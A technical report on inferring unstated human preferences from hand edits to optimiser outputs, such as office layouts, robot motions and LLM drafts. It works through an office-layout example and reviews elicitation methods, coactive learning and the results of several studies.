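# Learning Hidden Human Preferences from Manual Corrections to an Optimiser's Output

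## What an optimiser leaves out and what an edit can reveal

An optimiser is a program that searches for the best solution to a problem described in numbers. Companies use optimisers to draw up delivery routes, staff rosters and production plans, and some architects use them to lay out offices. The people who receive the result often change part of it by hand before they accept it. Such a change, which this report calls an edit and robotics researchers call a correction, may fix a mistake in the data or reflect a preference that nobody included in the problem description. If it reflects a preference, the difference between the original and edited solutions is evidence of what that preference is. Learning from edits means collecting this evidence, working out what the person cared about, and changing the search so that the next proposal needs less editing. The work draws on operations research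 (the mathematics of planning and allocation), machine learning and human-computer interaction.

### Objectives, constraints and trade-offs

An optimiser works from a description with three parts, which *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with delivery routing. The decision variables are the choices to make, here which vehicle visits each customer and in what order. The constraints rule out some answers, such as those where a vehicle visits two customers at once or arrives outside the hours a customer allows. The objective measures how good the remaining answers are, in this case by total distance driven.

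Few real problems involve distance alone. A criterion is any measurable property of a solution that someone may care about. The usual way to combine several criteria is a weighted sum, which is calculated by multiplying each criterion by a weight, a number that sets how much it counts, and adding the results.

Suppose a program scores every possible layout of a small ten-desk office from 0 to 10 on compactness (how little floor the desks take up), daylight, and desks facing the door (one point per desk). The client has asked only for a compact, bright office, so the stated weights are 1, 1 and 0. The optimiser proposes layout A, which scores (8, 6, 2). Its weighted total is 8 + 6 + 0 = 14, and no layout that fits the room has a higher total.

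*Project Discover* (Nagy, Lau and colleagues, 2017) describes how architects planned an Autodesk office in Toronto for up to 300 workers using six criteria, including daylight, outside views and the distance from each employee to preferred colleagues and amenities. Their program generated and scored 10,000 layouts over five days on one laptop. It did not need weights for the criteria because it looked for Pareto-optimal layouts, which cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. For example, a layout that scores 8 for compactness and 6 for daylight is better on those criteria than one that scores 7 and 6, whatever the client's priorities. But choosing between the first layout and one that scores 6 and 8 requires someone to decide how much each criterion matters.

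Weights settle that question, but *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (Song, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2025) points out that a weighted sum cannot reach every Pareto-optimal solution. Suppose the only layouts available score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on compactness and daylight. All three are Pareto-optimal. With equal weights of 1, the lopsided layouts score 10 and the balanced one scores 8, and unequal weights favour one of the lopsided layouts. A client who wants the balanced layout therefore cannot get it by adjusting the weights. The office example still uses a weighted sum because the arithmetic is easy to follow.

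### Why objectives are incomplete

Some goals that matter are hard to measure. Nagy and colleagues sorted architectural goals by how hard they are to compute: daylight, for which software already exists; employees' preferred style of working, for which they had to write their own tools; and beauty, which they left to the designers who finished the chosen layout by hand. A goal can move from the last group to the second if someone finds a way to measure it. In *Survey-Based Simulation of User Satisfaction for Generative Design in Architecture*, Villaggi, Stoddart and colleagues (2017) measured preferences that many people would have called qualitative and not tried to compute. They surveyed hundreds of employees about whom they wanted to sit near and how they liked to work, and then calculated how well different floor plans matched the answers.

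A survey only helps, though, if people can answer it. The abstract of *Learning What to Optimize*, a keynote talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes decision-makers who can recognise a good solution but cannot write what makes it good as a function. One of its examples is exam scheduling at Cornell University, where everyone wants a fair timetable but fairness is hard to write as an equation.

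Some preferences also form, or at least become conscious, only when a planner sees a proposal. Gaudreault, Quimper and colleagues, in *Designing a Generic Human-Machine Framework for Real-time Supply Chain Planning*, observe that planners discover some of their constraints only when they see a solution that violates them. Campigotto (2010), in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, goes further, saying that people learn what is possible from tentative solutions and may then add objectives or change the balance between the ones they had. The word "hidden" therefore fits some preferences better than others. A planner who always wanted Fridays free but forgot to mention it has a hidden preference, but if they start to care about Fridays only after seeing a bad one, the proposal helped create the preference, and a different proposal might have produced a different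 one.

### Habit, convention and taste

A hidden criterion is one that affects what people accept but is missing from the stated objective. Distinguishing three sources of such criteria is useful because they differ in how widely a lesson from one edit applies.

Habit is the narrowest thing an edit can reveal. A dispatcher might have sent the same driver to the same street for years, and put that driver back whenever the optimiser assigns someone else. The arrangement may once have had a reason that no longer holds. The program can use these edits to predict this dispatcher's next edit, but probably not those of other dispatchers.

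A cultural convention belongs to a group. In feng shui, the Chinese tradition of arranging buildings and furniture, a person at a desk should be able to see the door. A designer whose clients follow feng shui will turn the desks round, whatever the designer thinks of it. The same criterion will suit other clients who follow the tradition, even if they have never edited a layout.

The only standard for taste is the person's own liking. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had people steer the brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature and tint of photographs until they were satisfied. Two people could finish with different pictures and neither would be wrong. Someone who prefers muted colours in one photograph may well prefer them in the next, whereas a habit tied to one street applies only there.

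It can be impossible to tell from the edited solution alone why a designer made a change. A designer who turns desks towards the door may be doing so out of habit, following a client's convention, or may simply like how it looks.

### Adjusting a model and enriching it

Interactive optimisation deals with preferences nobody can specify in advance. In the procedure *LAPPI* (2025) describes, the system shows a solution, takes the user's feedback, revises the weights, constraints or other parts of the problem, and solves it again. Meignan and colleagues (2015) sort these methods by what the person contributes, and *Classification of Human Enrichment and Refinement in Interactive Optimization* (Zhang, Pazour and colleagues, 2023) builds on their taxonomy. The person may help the program solve an unchanged problem faster, which is search-oriented interaction, or contribute knowledge about the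 problem that the model lacks, which is problem-oriented interaction.

In problem-oriented work, the person can play two roles. An adjuster changes values inside a model but keeps its structure fixed, for instance by raising the weight on daylight. An enricher changes the structure by adding a criterion or a constraint. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a buyer knows that a supplier closes at weekends, so the model needs a new constraint on that supplier's availability.

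Of the 28 papers in the review, 21 treat the person only as an adjuster, four treat the person as an enricher, and three allow both roles. One of those three, a 1992 system for planning bulk sugar deliveries, let planners fix or change parts of the solution. In all 28, the user answers the same type of question in every round. The review covered only papers with an explicit mathematical programme, so it misses much of the work on interface design and robotics. Even so, the imbalance is large, and it matters for hidden criteria because better weights for the listed criteria do not add a missing one.

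### Four ways to find the missing part

The oldest method is to let people set the weights themselves. Song and colleagues list several design tools with a panel where designers or users adjust the weights by trial and error. Such a panel is easy to build, but its users must understand what a weight does. Campigotto warns that intuitively giving the highest weight to the most important criterion can produce thoroughly unsatisfactory solutions when the criteria interact in non-linear ways. Users also can't adjust the weight of a criterion that the panel doesn't include.

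Preference elicitation replaces the panel with questions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines the two common forms. A rating gives one solution a number, say from 1 to 10. A comparison records which of two solutions is better, or that they tie. Researchers favour comparisons largely because they assume people find them easier than ratings.

Ou and colleagues tested that assumption, among others, with 360 people who improved either photographs or summaries of news articles through one of six interfaces. People who rated one item at a time went through more rounds in both tasks than people who compared two, and they spent longer on each item. The result favours comparison, but not decisively. A comparison round shows two items, so fewer rounds need not mean fewer items judged. The two interfaces also used different learning algorithms, which the researchers had benchmarked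 against each other in simulation. For the text summaries, average satisfaction was 57 out of 100 with ratings and 64 with comparisons, but the difference was not significant.

Ratings and comparisons both have known faults. A person's sense of what deserves a 7 drifts as they rate more examples. Each comparison yields little information, and a set of comparisons can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Ou and colleagues recommend having people rank several items at once and mark how far apart they are.

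In editing, the person produces a better solution instead of judging ready-made ones. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2018), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation*, phrase the request as "please improve *a*, even a little", and they think it best suited to layouts and similar designs, where dragging an object is easier than describing what one wants. Song and colleagues built a system that works this way for headset users arranging virtual windows in a room. In one example, someone in a café drags a virtual music player next to a phone. The program calculates how that move changed each of its listed objectives, infers that the user cares about keeping windows near related physical objects, gives that objective priority, and rearranges the other windows to match. In a study with 12 people, participants made significantly fewer manual adjustments with this method than with two alternatives,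 although overall ratings of the experience did not differ significantly. The system's users are adjusters in the sense above, because the program can explain a move only through objectives already on its list.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the full set of possible comparisons narrows down a person's weights strictly more than the full set of possible corrections. A correction compares the corrected result only with the original proposal, from the same starting situation, while a comparison can involve any two results. However, the theorem concerns what each method could establish with unlimited answers, and does not show which method reveals more in the first five.

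Corrections also take effort, and how much depends heavily on the medium. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people who answered a robot's comparison questions reported an average physical demand of 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, against 31.7 for a separate group of 12 who had corrected a robot by moving it by hand. There was no sign that answering questions took more mental work. Dragging a desk across a screen takes far less physical effort than pushing a robot arm, so the physical gap should mostly disappear in layout work. The mental effort of inventing an improvement may remain, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rates demonstrations and descriptions as generally more demanding than other kinds of feedback. But a designer who has to deliver a finished plan would have made the edit anyway, so learning from it adds no work for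 the designer.

### Reading one edit

The designer turns three more desks in layout A to face the door. This takes slightly more floor space but doesn't change the daylight. The result is layout B, with scores of (7, 6, 5).

The edit carries information that a rating of A would not. It shows what changed, with compactness down by 1 and door-facing up by 3, and where, since the designer moved three particular desks and left the others in place. It also comes from someone who knew the room, disliked something in it enough to spend time changing it, and may have to answer for the outcome. But the edit doesn't show why the designer made it. The designer may have wanted people to see who comes in, or may have been getting three screens out of the glare from a window, in which case the desks face the door by coincidence. To address this, Dragone and colleagues sometimes ask the person after an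 edit why they prefer the new version.

The edit lowered the score on the stated objective from 14 to 7 + 6 + 0 = 13. No positive weights on compactness and daylight would make B win, because A scores higher on compactness and the same on daylight. If the designer was right to prefer B, something other than compactness and daylight must count.

Let *w* be the true weight on desks facing the door, and keep the other weights at 1. Layout A is then worth 14 + 2*w* and layout B is worth 13 + 5*w*. The designer chose B, so

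13 + 5*w* ≥ 14 + 2*w*, which gives *w* ≥ 1/3.

Each point of door-facing is worth at least a third of a point of compactness to this designer. The calculation gives a lower bound but no upper bound, so weights of 1/3 and 3 both fit the edit. To infer more, a learner needs a response model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their edits.

The figure of 1/3 also depends on the edit being deliberate and the stated weights being right. If compactness really deserves a weight of only 0.5, the same edit implies only that *w* ≥ 1/6. The example also makes the inference easier because the program already measures which way the desks face, even though it gives that measurement no weight. If nobody had thought to measure it, the program's records would show only that the designer's edit lost a point of compactness and gained nothing.

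## Collecting edits that can be interpreted

A before-and-after pair records an optimiser's proposed solution and a person's edited version of it. In the office example, the pair is layouts A and B. We can infer from them that *w*, the weight on desks facing the door, is at least 1/3, but only if the designer turned the desks because of the door. A fuller record can rule out some of the other explanations for an edit, and a well-chosen question can rule out more.

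### What to record

For the office edit, a useful record might contain the following.

| Entry | Office example | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and result | Complete drawings of A and B | Losing a criterion that nobody has measured yet |
| Order and time of changes | Three desks turned in a row, within two minutes | Counting one decision as three |
| Alternatives on view | Layout A only | Assuming the designer rejected layouts they never saw |
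| Constraints in force | The fire exit must stay clear | Mistaking a forced choice for a preference |
| Editor | The designer, acting for the client | Mixing different people's preferences |
| Locked and untouched parts | Two desks locked, five others left alone | Reading approval into something the designer could not change |

Storing the complete solutions matters most, because a program can calculate a new criterion from old solutions but not from old scores. The problem being solved matters too. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood*, store each answer a person gives together with the problem it concerned, because a route's length depends on that day's stops even if the planner's priorities stay the same.

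*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) reports that earlier real-time methods treated each of a person's corrections to a robot as independent, and proposes learning from the sequence instead. Order also matters in layout work. A designer may pull a desk away from the wall only to make room for a cabinet, so the first move makes little sense without the second.

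It also helps to log the type of each change. Clinicians correct names and doses in AI-drafted notes, but *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* shows that they also turn paragraphs into lists, move a patient's social history to another section and delete repeated text. A word-by-word comparison of the draft and the edited note may show a moved paragraph as a deletion and an addition, which makes it look as if the clinician objected to the content.

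### Why an untouched part is weak evidence

A designer may leave a desk unchanged for reasons other than approval. Five desks in layout B still face away from the door, but two of them are locked, and the designer may have lacked the room or time to turn the other three, or may have found the layout good enough. A learner that treated every untouched desk as approved would conclude that the designer wants only half the desks to face the door.

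People also miss things. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but did not eliminate them. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Similarly, a designer is more likely to move a badly placed desk than to notice that the plan has no coat rack.

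An untouched part of the output shows, at most, that the person tolerated it. If a designer moves a desk and then puts it back, that is better evidence that they approve of the original position, because they tried an alternative. This evidence is lost if the log keeps only the final version.

### One edit, several explanations

The main obstacle to interpreting edits is that one edit usually changes several criteria at once. When the designer turned the three desks towards the door, the desks also ended up further from the printer. Suppose the program scores distance from the printer from 0 to 10, and the score rises from 4 in layout A to 7 in layout B. Let *p* be the weight on that distance. Layout A is then worth 14 + 2*w* + 4*p* and layout B is worth 13 + 5*w* + 7*p*. The designer preferred B, so

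3*w* + 3*p* ≥ 1, which gives *w* + *p* ≥ 1/3.

This edit could come from either a designer who cares only about the door (*w* = 1/3, *p* = 0) or one who cares only about getting away from the printer (*w* = 0, *p* = 1/3). Seeing the same edit in ten more offices wouldn't help distinguish them if the printer were always in the same place, because each edit would constrain only the sum of the two weights.

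Now suppose the designer goes back to layout B and moves only the printer, bringing it closer to the desks. The distance score falls from 7 to 4 and the other scores stay the same. If the designer prefers the new version, then 4*p* ≥ 7*p*, so *p* cannot be positive. Distance from the printer therefore can't explain the first edit, and *w* must be at least 1/3. If the designer had moved the printer further away instead, the edit would have shown that distance from the printer matters, but not whether facing the door matters too.

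Robotics researchers have the same problem. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes letting people rearrange the objects around the robot as well as correct its motion. A simpler approach is to assume that the person meant to change only the criterion that changed most. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) tests this rule on a robot carrying a cup, where someone who pushes the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup by accident.

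A simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves by mistake had to correct the robot for 5.24 time steps on average when it learned from every change, and 3.56 when it learned only from the largest. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two methods performed identically. The researchers then tested both methods on a real robot arm with 12 people. The largest-change rule learned more accurate weights when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the rule was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the right height. People spent about as long on corrections, and used about as much force, with either method.

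The rule would not settle the office case, because door-facing and distance from the printer both rise by 3. The criteria also need a common scale before anyone can apply the rule. If the program measured distance from the printer in centimetres, that distance would nearly always show the largest change.

### What the timing of a correction adds

Someone who corrects a moving robot also chooses when to step in. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) investigated whether this timing helps to show what the person wants. They used data from 120 people who had each supervised a robot arm during 64 attempts to put blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and participants could grab it at any point. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed planned paths.

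For the first correction in each attempt, the researchers estimated where the person wanted the block to go from when the person intervened, from the position and direction of their first push, and from both together. Using both gave the most accurate estimates for corrections within the first 70, 80 or 90% of the planned motion. But when the data also included corrections from the last tenth, using both was less accurate than using position and direction alone.

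By that stage the arm was usually close to the intended hole, so its position already showed the goal. That explains why timing added little, but not why it made the estimate worse. This may have happened because the formula that combined the two gave timing a fixed weight of 0.8 and position 0.2, even when position was the better clue. When the researchers used the point where people let go of the arm, adding timing did not improve the estimate at any stage.

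An edit log for a finished layout resembles that last case, because it shows where every desk ended up. On this evidence, timing should help most when a program predicts the rest of an edit in progress, for example by offering to turn the other two desks after the designer has turned one. In earlier work by Wang and colleagues, people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent, so timing also depends on what people think of the machine.

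In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) took 876 corrections from the same data and turned the robot's behaviour before and after each intervention into preference pairs. For the behaviour after the intervention, they assumed that the person preferred the corrected motion to the planned motion it replaced, and compared the two at 30 matching points. For the behaviour before it, they assumed that the person liked each moment less than the previous one until stepping in. They also tried assuming that satisfaction first rose to a peak and then fell, but this worked less well.

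Pairs from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the goal, and pairs from before it were better for forecasting when someone would step in. A model that used both did well at both tasks, which Wang and Fitzgerald take as evidence that the two sources are complementary. They may be, but the combined model was not significantly better at either task than the model that used only the steady decline before the intervention. Neither study had a robot act on what it had learned, so it is unclear whether recording the timing would reduce the number of corrections people make later.

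### When to ask instead of waiting

The designer may never move only the printer, so the program can show layout B with the printer in two places and ask which version is better. This question is worth asking when the edits so far fit several explanations, those explanations lead to different next layouts, and the designer's ordinary edits are unlikely to show which explanation is right.

*Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (Gajos and Weld, 2005) describes ARNAULD, an early system that combined users' own changes with questions. Gajos and Weld connected it to SUPPLE, a program that designs on-screen control panels by minimising a weighted sum of more than forty factors. Users could right-click a control and choose another form for it, such as a slider instead of a drop-down list, and ARNAULD recorded the choice as a preference. It could also show users two versions and ask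 which was better.

Changing one control could affect the rest of the panel. Sliders take up more room than lists, for example, so adding them might make SUPPLE split the panel into tabs. When that happened, ARNAULD also asked the user whether the whole panel had improved. When it generated its own questions, it usually began by asking the user to compare two versions of one control in isolation, with everything else equal. If the choice would affect other parts of the panel, it then asked for a comparison of whole panels.

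Some changes still had two possible explanations. A user who replaced sliders with lists might prefer lists, or might only be making room to get rid of the tabs. Gajos and Weld had ARNAULD treat such a change as a preference for lists, because they expected that to be right in the vast majority of cases. ARNAULD also treated each choice as evidence only that the new version was better than the one it replaced, not that it was the best possible.

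Four experienced programmers tried the system, and all of them produced good weights in 10 to 15 minutes. Two were SUPPLE developers who had first spent 20 to 40 minutes setting the weights by hand, and their answers then contradicted their own weights 26% and 22% of the time. One user asked for an undo button that would also remove the action from the learner's evidence. The test was informal and very small, but the request is sensible for any edit log, because someone who undoes a mistake shouldn't also have to correct what the program learned from it.

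### Choosing the next pair

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes adaptive questioning, in which the program uses earlier answers to design a pair that will shrink the set of possible preferences. Suppose the program knows that the designer's *w* lies between 1/3 and 3. It could show layout B next to a more spacious layout that scores (2, 6, 8), with the printer equally far away in both. B is worth 13 + 5*w* and the other layout is worth 8 + 8*w*, so they tie when *w* = 5/3, the midpoint of the range. Either choice halves the range, and five questions of this kind would narrow it to a width of less than 0.1.

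More criteria require more comparisons. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that any method needs at least on the order of *d* log(1/ε) comparisons, where *d* is the number of criteria and ε is the acceptable error. Greater precision therefore takes fairly few extra comparisons, because each halving of the error adds the same number, but that number grows with each added criterion.

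Halving also relies on correct answers, because one mistake can discard the half that contains the true weight. Gajos and Weld simulated users who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. A method designed to narrow all the weights evenly did noticeably worse than it had without errors, because it was slow to return to the weights a mistake had affected. Another method, which based its questions on the compromises in ARNAULD's current best panels, still reached nearly ideal results after about 25 questions.

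Taillandier and Gaffuri (2012), in *Objective Function Designing Led by User Preferences Acquisition*, suggest a fixed order for the questions. The program starts with pairs that score the same on every measure. If the person still prefers one of them, the list of measures must be incomplete. It then shows pairs that differ on one measure, pairs that differ on two, and finally random pairs. In a test on simplifying the shapes of buildings on maps, an expert answered 50 questions, and the resulting objective matched the expert's preferences in 45 of 50 new comparisons. Some of the mismatches arose because the measures did not capture everything the expert could see.

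For large problems, finding a good pair of solutions can take a long time. The Choice Perceptron, an earlier method, solves two optimisation problems for every question. This took 52 seconds on average in a routing problem with 20 stops, and exceeded a five-minute limit with 100 stops. Defresne and colleagues instead generate 10,000 rough solutions in advance, some of which may break a constraint, and choose pairs from that pool. Selection then took at most 0.05 seconds, after less than 20 minutes of preparation for the largest problem.

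Their program keeps 25 different guesses at the person's weights. For question number *t*, it gives each solution in the pool the score

(1 − 1/*t*) × average predicted value + (1/*t*) × disagreement among the guesses.

The first question therefore depends only on disagreement, and by the tenth, predicted value makes up 90% of the score. For routing, the program also sorts the pool into five groups of similar solutions, picks two groups at random and shows the top-scoring solution from each. Without the groups, 98% of the pairs were near-duplicates, and simulated users had no preference in 8% of cases, compared with 0.7% with the groups. The share of simulated users satisfied with the final route was 40% without the groups and 100% with them.

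On routes with 10 stops, the new method needed 20 questions to come within 10% of the best possible result, while the Choice Perceptron needed 66. On a task of choosing computer parts, the new method needed 50 and the Choice Perceptron 51, though the new method's final results were better. Simulated users answered all the questions in both tasks.

Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, tested a related method, MACHOP, on real people. It learns which explanations of a Sudoku move someone finds easiest to follow. The researchers noticed that the Choice Perceptron often showed an option that was no better than the other on any criterion, which made the answer obvious. MACHOP requires each option to be better on something. It also gives every criterion *i* a priority for being varied in the next pair:

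*q* + 2√(ln *n* / *N*).

Here *n* is the number of questions so far, *N* is the number that varied criterion *i*, and *q* is the share of those *N* questions in which the person chose the option that did better on *i*. Suppose that of ten questions about the office so far, eight have varied compactness, and the designer chose the more compact layout in six of them. Only one has varied daylight, and the designer chose the darker layout. Compactness gets a priority of 1.8 and daylight gets 3.0, so the program puts more emphasis on varying daylight next.

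### What questions cost the user

Thirty people answered MACHOP's questions and then compared its explanations with a standard choice, the shortest explanation available. After 10 questions, they preferred the standard explanation 52% of the time and MACHOP's only 25%. They preferred MACHOP's 71% of the time after 30 questions and 73% after 50. Stopping after 10 questions would have been worse for them than not learning at all, and the last 20 questions brought almost no benefit.

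Each person judged about 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes, and most of those pairs were used to evaluate the results. At roughly 7 to 14 seconds per pair, 30 questions would take three to seven minutes, plus two or three seconds of waiting before each one. Floor plans would probably take longer because there is more to compare. Some of ARNAULD's users found it hard to spot every difference between two complex panels, and Gajos and Weld suggested marking the differences in colour.

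Showing more options at once means fewer rounds, but each round takes longer. In the experiment by Ou and colleagues, people who ranked several items took longer per round than people who compared two, but no longer per item. People who had to rank items without ties also chose "I don't know" more often than those who could mark items as equal. A log should record "equal" and "I don't know" as separate answers, because only "equal" gives information about *w*. If the designer says that layout B and the more spacious layout are equally good, *w* must be close to 5/3.

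## From one edit to a change in the weights

The designer's edit shows that layout B suits them better than layout A, provided they made the change on purpose. To turn that preference into new weights, a program needs a further assumption, either that B is the layout the designer wanted all along or that it is only an improvement on A. The program could also ignore what changed and use the amount of work the edit took.

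### Three readings of an edit

If B is the target, the designer preferred it to every other layout that fits the room. One of these is the more spacious layout that scores (2, 6, 8), worth 8 + 8*w* when *w* is the weight on desks facing the door. The designer stopped at B, so 13 + 5*w* ≥ 8 + 8*w*, which gives *w* ≤ 5/3. The comparison with A still gives *w* ≥ 1/3, so *w* is between 1/3 and 5/3 under the target reading.

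If B is merely better than A, only the lower limit of 1/3 holds. The designer might prefer the spacious layout to both but not have thought of it, or not have had time to move that many desks. The improvement reading therefore gives less information, but it is safer when the person had no realistic chance of finding the best solution.

The third reading uses the edit cost, which measures how much a person had to change before accepting a solution. The designer turned three desks, so layout A has an edit cost of 3. That number doesn't determine which way to move the weights. But given the edit costs of many layouts, a program could learn to predict the edit cost from a layout's properties, and then look for layouts that should need few changes.

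*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) unites the target and improvement readings by treating the person's action in both as a choice from a set of options. For a demonstration of ideal behaviour, the set contains everything the person could have done. For an improvement, it contains only the original and the new version. Corrections to a moving robot fall between the two, since the person chooses from all the pushes possible at that moment. A larger set lets the program learn more from each choice, but the program usually can't observe which options the person considered, and a wrong guess distorts what it learns.

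### Why none of the readings always works best

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared the three readings for language models whose users edit their drafts. Each record contains a request, the model's draft and the user's edited text. From these records they derived three ways of training the model:

- Supervised fine-tuning treats the edited text as the target. It trains the model to produce that text when it receives the original request.
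- Preference learning treats the edited text as better than the draft. It raises the probability of the edited text relative to the draft, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- Cost learning first fits a function that predicts how heavily users will edit a draft. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to write drafts with a low predicted cost. To be cautious, it uses the highest prediction from all the cost functions that fit the records.

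To compare these methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues needed a response model. Theirs centres on what they call the balance equation:

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = *π*\*(*y′* | *x*) / *π*\*(*y* | *x*).

Here *x* is the request, and *y* and *y′* are two possible texts. The left side compares how often users would edit *y* into *y′* with how often they would edit *y′* into *y*. The *π*\* on the right side is the ideal model, which keeps the expected edit cost low without moving too far from the original model. If the ideal model would write *y′* four times as often as *y*, users should edit *y* into *y′* four times as often as the reverse.

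A second assumption is that users turn any draft straight into the best text with probability at least *γ*. Together, the two assumptions imply that editing leaves at most 1 − *γ* of the original distance between the texts and what the ideal model would write. This is at most a tenth of the distance when *γ* = 0.9, but could be as much as nine tenths when *γ* = 0.1.

This explains the main weakness of supervised fine-tuning. A model trained to copy edited texts also copies their remaining faults, and adding similar records does not help. Preference learning can do better because it needs only a record of which version is better. But its records must cover the kinds of text the trained model might produce, and if coverage is poor, it may need a great many. Cost learning is the most efficient method when the cost function is simple, such as a weighted sum of a few properties, and the original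 model produces good drafts reasonably often.

The balance equation is a strong assumption. Misra and colleagues show that it can hold using the example of a user who jumps to the best text with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a text at random, but people do not edit this way. The definition of the ideal model also equates good drafts with drafts that users leave alone, although people also leave errors they do not notice.

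Since nobody knows in advance which conditions will hold, Misra and colleagues propose training several models and choosing among them during use. For each request, the program picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − *c*√(ln *t* / *N*).

Here *t* is the number of requests so far, *N* is how many of them that model handled, and *c* is a constant. The subtracted term favours rarely used models, much as MACHOP's formula favours criteria it has seldom varied.

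The researchers tested the approach on summaries and emails, two writing tasks adapted from earlier work. A second language model simulated the user and edited drafts to match a list of preferences hidden from the first model. For training, they collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two simulated editors. The thorough editor applied every preference on the list, and the partial editor applied only some of them each time. The trained models then wrote 200 drafts for the thorough editor, and the researchers repeated this three times. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

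| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor in training | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both methods in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

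As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning on summaries did much worse after training on partial edits. On emails, the type of editor did not affect preference learning. On summaries, however, preference learning from the thorough editor's edits gave worse results than no training at all, which the theory does not explain. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, though the researchers trimmed the repetition before measuring the cost.

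Choosing during use did not come first in any column. Misra and colleagues instead emphasise how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst case. That gap was 0.159 for choosing during use and 0.161 for the single model trained with both methods, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both gaps were far smaller than those for supervised fine-tuning (0.577) or preference learning (0.870) alone. These results support combining readings, but give little reason to prefer either way of doing so. No human edited anything in these tests, and the researchers left out cost learning because it was too difficult to implement.

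### Learning from improvements

Coactive learning is the standard way to learn weights from edits that improve a solution without perfecting it. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced it for cases where neither the program nor the user can find the best solution alone. The program can search through far more solutions than a person can, but it lacks the weights that represent what the person values. A longer version of the work, *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), assumes that the user doesn't know the true weights either. The user only has to find a better solution than the one the program proposed.

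In each round, the program proposes the solution with the highest score under its current weights, and the user returns an edited version. The program then updates every weight:

new weight = old weight + (score of the edited version − score of the proposal).

The scores in brackets are for the criterion that the weight belongs to. A criterion gains weight if the edit raised its score and loses weight if the edit lowered it. If the user accepts the proposal unchanged, the weights stay the same.

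Shivaswamy and Joachims measure how well this works by regret, which is the true value of the best possible solution minus the true value of the proposal. An edit is *α*-informative if it recovers at least a fraction *α* of the regret. Suppose *w* is really 0.6, so that layout A is worth 15.2 to the designer and B is worth 16. If the best layout that fits the room is worth 17.2, then A has a regret of 2 and the edit recovers 0.8 of it, so *α* can be as high as 0.4. A slack term *ξ* records the shortfall for edits that recover less than the chosen *α* or make things worse.

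After *T* rounds, the average regret is at most

2*R*‖*w*\*‖ / (*α*√*T*) + (1 / (*αT*)) × the sum of all the *ξ*.

*R* is the maximum length of a solution's score vector, and ‖*w*\*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. If every edit is *α*-informative, the second part is zero, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit. The method can be run without knowing *α*.

The proof is short. It starts with all the weights at zero and compares two quantities as the rounds go by.

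1. Each proposal had the highest score under the current weights, so the edited version scores no higher under them. The update therefore never points in the same direction as the current weights, and this keeps them from growing quickly. After *T* rounds, the length of the weight vector is at most 2*R*√*T*.
2. Multiply each learned weight by the matching true weight and add up the results. Every edit increases this total by exactly the true value that the edit gained.
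3. That total can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is at most 2*R*√*T* × ‖*w*\*‖. The edits' combined gain therefore can't exceed this either. Each gain is at least *α* times the regret, so dividing by *α* and *T* gives the limit on average regret.

So users cannot keep making large improvements every round. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate in general.

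But the guarantee is weak for the first few edits. Three scores of up to 10 give *R* ≈ 17.3, and true weights of (1, 1, 0.6) have a length of about 1.54. With *α* = 0.4 and no slack, the limit is about 133/√*T*, so it takes roughly 17,700 edits to guarantee an average regret below 1. A real program would probably reach that level far sooner, because the limit covers the worst possible sequence of rooms and edits. If the designer's edits keep falling short by the same amount, the slack term in the limit never shrinks.

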